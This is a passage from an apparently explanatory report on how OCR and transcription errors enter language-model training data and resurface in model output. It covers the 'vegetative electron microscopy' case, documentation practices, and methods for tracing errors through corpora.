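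The main obstacle to converting again is often access to the scans. In slides about their work, Kanerva and colleagues say they chose correction because they had only the text, since a company owns the scanned collection, and because running OCR again was too expensive. They have since used Llama 3.3 70B on a supercomputer to correct all of the roughly 180,000 books, but were still evaluating the result when they presented it. If they had had the page images, a small OCR model might have converted the books again for less money.

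Converting again can introduce new errors, such as modernised spelling and invented text, so builders should test the new recogniser on a hand-transcribed sample and keep the old output for comparison. They also have to repeat the cleaning and the search for duplicates because the text has changed.

### What must survive from the first conversion

To convert a page again, a builder needs the scan at its original resolution. For speech, the builder needs the recording and preferably the start and end times of each passage.

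Each passage also needs a link to its page or its place in the recording. Without one, a builder who finds a damaged paragraph has to search the whole collection for its source. A web link alone is risky, because access can change and sources can disappear. The OCR text of the Polish National Library was behind a login when Kocur collected the Polish corpus in the summer of 2026, but it was freely available by November.

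Recording the name and version of the recogniser that produced each page also lets a builder convert again only the pages affected by a bug. The olmOCR 2 paper, for example, reports a bug that had led the recogniser to invent text on blank pages. Without a record of versions, a builder would have to convert every page again or leave the errors in.

### Which option to choose

None of these studies trained language models on the same texts after all five treatments, so the recommendations below are based on judgement. A "general corpus" is very large and has plenty of other text. A "specialist corpus" is built for a particular period, dialect or field, and each of its documents is hard to replace.

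| Damage | General corpus | Specialist corpus | Specialist corpus, original lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray symbols, headers, watermarks | Clean with patterns | Clean with patterns | Clean with patterns |
| Garbled common words | Keep, or drop the worst documents | Convert again | Correct with a model tested on similar text |
| Damaged names, dates and amounts | Keep | Convert again and compare two recognisers | Leave the damage visible |
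| Mixed columns or missing text | Drop the passage | Convert again with better layout software | Drop the passage |
| Flattened tables | Drop the lines | Convert again with a table converter | Move the lines to a separate file |
| Invented text and loops | Drop the passage | Convert again, after removing blank pages or silence | Drop the passage |
| Modernised spelling or dialect | Keep | Convert again with a recogniser that copies the original forms | Keep and label |

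Post-correction appears only once in the table because it suits a fairly narrow case, where the original is gone, the text is hard to replace, and most of the errors are in words that can be inferred from context. It would also suit a general corpus if the builder already had a good corrector and spare computing time.

### What the documentation should record

A later user can undo a bad decision only if the builder recorded it. Guo and Wei (2026), in *From OCR to Analysis*, propose keeping the raw OCR text unchanged and storing each correction as a separate record. In their example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74, and no person has approved the change. A user who accepts corrections with confidence above 0.70 gets "Madison", while one who requires human approval keeps "Madifon".

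Each record gives the position of the change in the raw text. If positions referred to the corrected text, adding one letter near the start of a document would shift every later position. Guo and Wei compare this scheme with ALTO, hOCR and PAGE-XML, the usual formats for OCR output. These formats record where text is on the page but, according to Guo and Wei, do not provide a history of edits that software can replay.

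Kocur applies a similar idea to filtering. A ledger lists each document that failed a content test, along with the settings in force at the time. If someone later relaxes a threshold, the software can identify which rejected documents to recheck.

Documentation for a converted dataset should include:

- the source of each document, with a page number or time range for each passage
- where the scan or recording is now, and who can get access to it
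- the name, version and settings of the recogniser and the layout or voice-detection software
- the raw output, with confidence scores and alternative guesses where the recogniser provides them
- every cleaning rule and threshold, with the amount of text and the share of digits it removed
- a list of rejected documents and the reason for each rejection
- every correction, with the original text, its position, the program or person responsible, the confidence and whether anyone reviewed it
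- error rates from a hand-checked sample, given separately for each language, period and type of source
- pages and recordings that failed to convert

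## Tracing an error into what a model says

A conversion error that nobody catches before training can reappear in the model's output. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that resembles the name of a real laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy, in which a beam of electrons sweeps across a specimen.

### How the phrase spread

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them joined words from neighbouring columns. In the 1959 paper, the left column contains the phrase "the vegetative cell wall", with "vegetative" directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right column.

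Decades later, two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, and it became more common in the 2020s. According to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn and fraudulent research, a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found more papers with the phrase, most by authors from Iran. He guessed that it came from the 1959 scan and that a language model had picked it up. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

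The publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had found, citing several problems besides the wording. MDPI changed the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although its paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. It later issued a correction.

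### What the test on language models showed

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The team also published probabilities from one prompt for a version of GPT-3.5. The 17 most likely completions were all the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

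This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training text, because a model that never trained on those words together would be unlikely to join them consistently. The results for the earlier models are harder to interpret. GPT-2 may have trained on the phrase without learning it, since larger models are better at memorising rare strings and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. BERT is a poor comparison because it learned to fill gaps in sentences, whereas the GPT models continue a text from left to right.

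The test also doesn't show which documents GPT-3 learned the phrase from. The snippets came from the 1950s papers, which suggests that it learned the phrase from the scans. But the 2017 and 2019 papers were probably online when OpenAI collected its training data, and a model that had learned the phrase from them might also produce it after a passage about bacteria and microscopes.

The link to Common Crawl is also an inference. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the team could trace the phrase to that archive only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists it as a source. OpenAI also used books and Wikipedia, and it has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can look for the scans in it. Snoswell and colleagues call Common Crawl only the "most likely vector".

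### Papers that needed no language model

GPT-3 did not exist in 2017 or 2019, so it can't have put the phrase into those two papers. Readers of Retraction Watch's article suggested a simpler cause. The Persian words for "scanning" (روبشی) and "vegetative" (رویشی) differ only in the third letter, which has one dot below it in "scanning" and two in "vegetative". A typing mistake or a careless translation could therefore turn "scanning" into "vegetative". Snoswell and colleagues accept this explanation for the two early papers.

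A translation error would also explain why most of the authors were Iranian, which is hard to explain by a fault in models used worldwide. MDPI's correction is also consistent with a translation error, because it replaced "vegetative" with "scanning".

The phrase in the later papers could come from a mistyped Persian word, a language model, or both. A good translation program should use the context to correct the mistyped word to "scanning", but one built on a model that has learned the English phrase might leave the mistake in. Magazinov suspected a network of plagiarising machine-written text, so authors may also have copied from each other. Snoswell and colleagues did not determine which of the 22 papers got the phrase from a language model.

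The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* calls the contamination of training data "purported". That caution is appropriate for the claim that models put the phrase into the papers, but there is much stronger evidence that GPT-3 had learned it.

The team does not seem to have published further work on the phrase, and no one seems to have published tests of it on models from 2026. A new test would also be harder to interpret, because news articles have repeated the phrase many times since early 2025 and a recent model could have learned it from reports about the error.

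### A procedure for testing other errors

The same approach, with some additions, can test whether a model has learned any suspected conversion error:

1. Choose an error whose exact wording is unlikely to arise in any other way.
2. Count it in a searchable corpus, and read the documents that contain it.
3. Prompt the model with the words that come before the error.
4. Compare the probability of the error with those of the correct wording and of a control phrase that is equally wrong but absent from the corpus.
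5. Repeat the test on models trained before and after the error spread.
6. If the training data is public, trace the model's output back to matching documents.

Snoswell and colleagues did the third and fifth steps. They wrote in April 2025 that most researchers outside large technology companies lacked the computing resources to work with all of Common Crawl, which made the second step difficult.

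### Counting the error in a corpus

Two months later, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented a search engine that counts exact strings in 46 terabytes of text and retrieves the documents that contain them. Anyone can use it through a web page.

The engine doesn't read through the whole corpus for each search. Its index comes from sorting every position in the text alphabetically by the characters that follow, so that all occurrences of a string end up next to each other. To save space, the index stores mainly the character before each position, in this sorted order. For the word "banana", with $ marking the end, the sorted list looks like this:

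| Row | Text from this position | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $ | a |
| 1 | a$ | n |
| 2 | ana$ | n |
| 3 | anana$ | b |
| 4 | banana$ | $ |
| 5 | na$ | a |
| 6 | nana$ | a |

To count "an", the engine starts with the last letter. Rows 5 and 6 begin with "n", and both have an "a" before them, so "an" occurs twice. To search for a longer string, the engine has to find the rows that begin with "an", which it does with this formula:

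new boundary = *C*(*c*) + rank(*c*, *i*)

*C*(*c*) is the number of characters in the text that sort before the character *c*, and rank(*c*, *i*) is the number of times *c* appears in the last column above row *i*. Rows 5 and 6 begin with "n", so the current boundaries are 5 and 7. For "a", *C* is 1 and the ranks at those boundaries are 1 and 3. Adding *C* to each rank gives the new boundaries, 2 and 4, which contain the rows beginning with "an", rows 2 and 3. The engine repeats this step for each earlier character of the string.

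Searching for a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, and searching for one of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. The index uses raw bytes, so a search can find fragments and garbled words as easily as normal ones. But a line break is a different character from a space, so someone looking for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also need to search for versions with a line break between the words, as well as for the variant "vegetative electron microscope".

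The date of the corpus matters as much as the count. Xu and colleagues indexed three releases of Common Crawl from January to March 2025, which may include early reports about the phrase. They also indexed the Pile, a 2020 dataset from before the phrase attracted any attention. Finding the phrase there would show that it was already circulating around the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, though not that GPT-3 trained on the same copy.

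### Prompting without supplying the error

If the prompt contains the error, the model may copy it. *MultiOCR-QA* (2025), which presents a dataset of questions about OCR text, gives an example in German. When asked who read out a report, a model answered "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying a misspelling of "Bürgermeister" (mayor) from the OCR text in the prompt. Testers should also turn off web search, because a chatbot could find an article about the error and quote it.

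After "vegetative", a model should give "cell" a much higher probability than "electron". If it doesn't, the error is likely to appear in its output. But "electron" could also get a fairly high probability because electron microscopy is a common technique and the passage is about microscopes, so the test also needs a control phrase.

"Vegetative light microscopy" is a suitable control, because light microscopy is a real technique and the whole phrase is equally meaningless. The tester can compare how strongly the model prefers "electron" to "light" after "vegetative" and in a neutral sentence:

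excess = [P(electron | vegetative) / P(light | vegetative)] ÷ [P(electron | neutral) / P(light | neutral)]

Suppose that after "vegetative" the model gives "electron" a probability of 2% and "light" 0.01%, a ratio of 200. In a neutral sentence such as "we examined the samples by", it gives them 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. The excess, which is the first ratio divided by the second, is about 67, which suggests that the model has learned the phrase. An excess near 1 would mean that "electron" is more probable only because electron microscopy is the more common technique. A single neutral sentence could give an unusual ratio by chance, so it is better to use several.

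What a test shows also depends on the passage used as the prompt. A model that produces the phrase only after a snippet of the original paper may have memorised that page. If it also produces the phrase in a new sentence about laboratory methods, it has learned the phrase as a technical term and could suggest it to someone writing a paper. Snoswell and colleagues used snippets of the originals, so their test gives little evidence of how often GPT-3 would have suggested the phrase to an author.

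### Comparing models and tracing their output

GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in size as well as training data, so a cleaner comparison would test one small model before and after further training on documents that contain the error. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that makes a similar comparison for "fact tracing", which means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. The benchmark counts a fact as new only if the model gets it right after the extra training but not before. A matched-pair experiment on a conversion error would also train a second copy of the small model on the corrected documents.

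If a model's training data is public, researchers can also start from its output and look for the source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for Ai2's OLMo models. It searches 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response, in five steps:

1. Starting from each word of the response, it finds the longest passage that appears verbatim in the training data, and drops passages that lie inside longer ones.
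2. It multiplies together the frequencies of each passage's tokens and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the prompt and the whole response.

The second step can remove the error a researcher is looking for. The tool keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response, or about 23 passages for an average response of 458 tokens. It could easily drop a three-word error and keep longer passages of ordinary text, so searching the corpus directly for a known error is safer.

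Exact matching also fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method, HST, on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. A model that has learned a wrong date could cause the same problem by stating it in a new sentence, which may match no document or thousands of unrelated ones.

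Even an exact match does not prove where the model learned something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes OLMoTrace as a way to identify and attribute memorised content, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, but they require too much computing to use on trillions of tokens.

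### Other traces of scanning in model output

In the clearest other case, a model reproduced a scanning notice. Hayk Grigorian, a student at Muhlenberg College, trained a series of small models on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875, a hobby project according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*. The project's page, *TimeCapsule LLM*, reports that a version with 123 million parameters still printed "Digitized by Google".

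The evidence about the source is stronger here than for the microscopy phrase. Grigorian trained the model from scratch on about 435 megabytes of these texts. No Victorian book was printed with that notice, so the model must have learned it from the digitised copies, where a simple cleaning script could have deleted it.

A sample from a later version, with 700 million parameters, contains "as many re counted" and "will be'known". The split word and the stray apostrophe look like OCR errors, but a small model that often writes incoherent sentences could also produce them without copying them from its training text. Searching that text for both strings would be a simple first check.

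An apparent error may also be a genuine old spelling. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes a sample of talkie's output in which a gentleman should not call on a lady "oftner than once a fortnight". The OCR software may have dropped a letter from "oftener", the source may have used "oftner", which is a genuine old spelling, or the model may have made the mistake itself. To decide between the first two explanations, someone would have to find the word in the training text and look at the scanned pages.

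An unusual misspelling of a name can be a good test case. Of the names that YouTube got wrong in the radio credits, "Michael Owinger" would be a better choice than "Candace Wong" because it probably appears in few other sources.

Stock caption phrases are also difficult to trace. A language model that ends a text with "thanks for watching" may have learned the phrase from a transcript in which Whisper hallucinated it, or from an accurate one, since many people end their videos that way. The credit to the Amara.org community is more distinctive, but it also appears in genuine subtitles.

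Strange output can have causes unrelated to conversion. Freethink cites Google's AI advising people to put glue on pizza, advice that the news site 404 Media traced to a Reddit post.

### How published errors return to training data

If someone publishes a model's text without noticing an error in it, the next web crawl may collect the error. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that such errors would cause more problems as datasets take in more model-written text.

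Many published papers already contain text modified by language models, and this text can return to training data. *AI in transplantation*, an editorial in a medical journal, cites an estimate that models had modified up to 22% of computer science abstracts and about 9% of those in the life sciences. Most of these changes are probably harmless polishing, but false details also get published. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that references invented by models were spreading through the scientific literature. These references show that authors publish models' mistakes even when a quick search would expose them, though the mistakes are not conversion errors.

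Correcting the original scan does not remove an error that has spread to new documents. If the two 1950s papers were converted again with their columns separated correctly, the 22 later papers would still contain the phrase. Those papers were typed on a computer, so checks for OCR errors are unlikely to flag them. Their number also makes the phrase look better established than it is, because papers that copied it from each other or from a model are not independent sources.

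Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter could remove the phrase from training data but would also remove articles that explain the mistake. Publishers can use the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for known signs of fraud and machine-written text. It now flags the phrase, but it can't find an error that nobody has reported.

Publishers can also make errors harder to trace when they correct them. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics research, reports that some have removed telltale AI phrases from papers without a clear correction notice. Future crawls then collect the cleaner text, but older copies remain in existing datasets. Researchers may be unable to tell when a phrase appeared or why it was removed.

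### Why one case does not give a rate

A chemist noticed "vegetative electron microscopy" because it was absurd. A wrong year or a slightly misspelt surname is much less likely to be noticed, so model output could contain many more conversion errors than the few known cases. The rate could also be low, because many errors appear only once in a corpus and a model may never learn them. Snoswell and colleagues think it highly likely that other such phrases exist, but their method can only test errors that somebody has already found.

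To estimate how often models learn conversion errors, researchers would have to choose the errors at random. They could draw 300 from a hand-checked sample of an open model's training text, give the model the words before each one, and check whether it prefers the error to the correct version. If it never did, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1%. They should test repeated errors separately from isolated ones. They would also need a control set of similar errors that do not appear in the training text, because a model sometimes prefers a wrong word that it did not learn from a bad scan.
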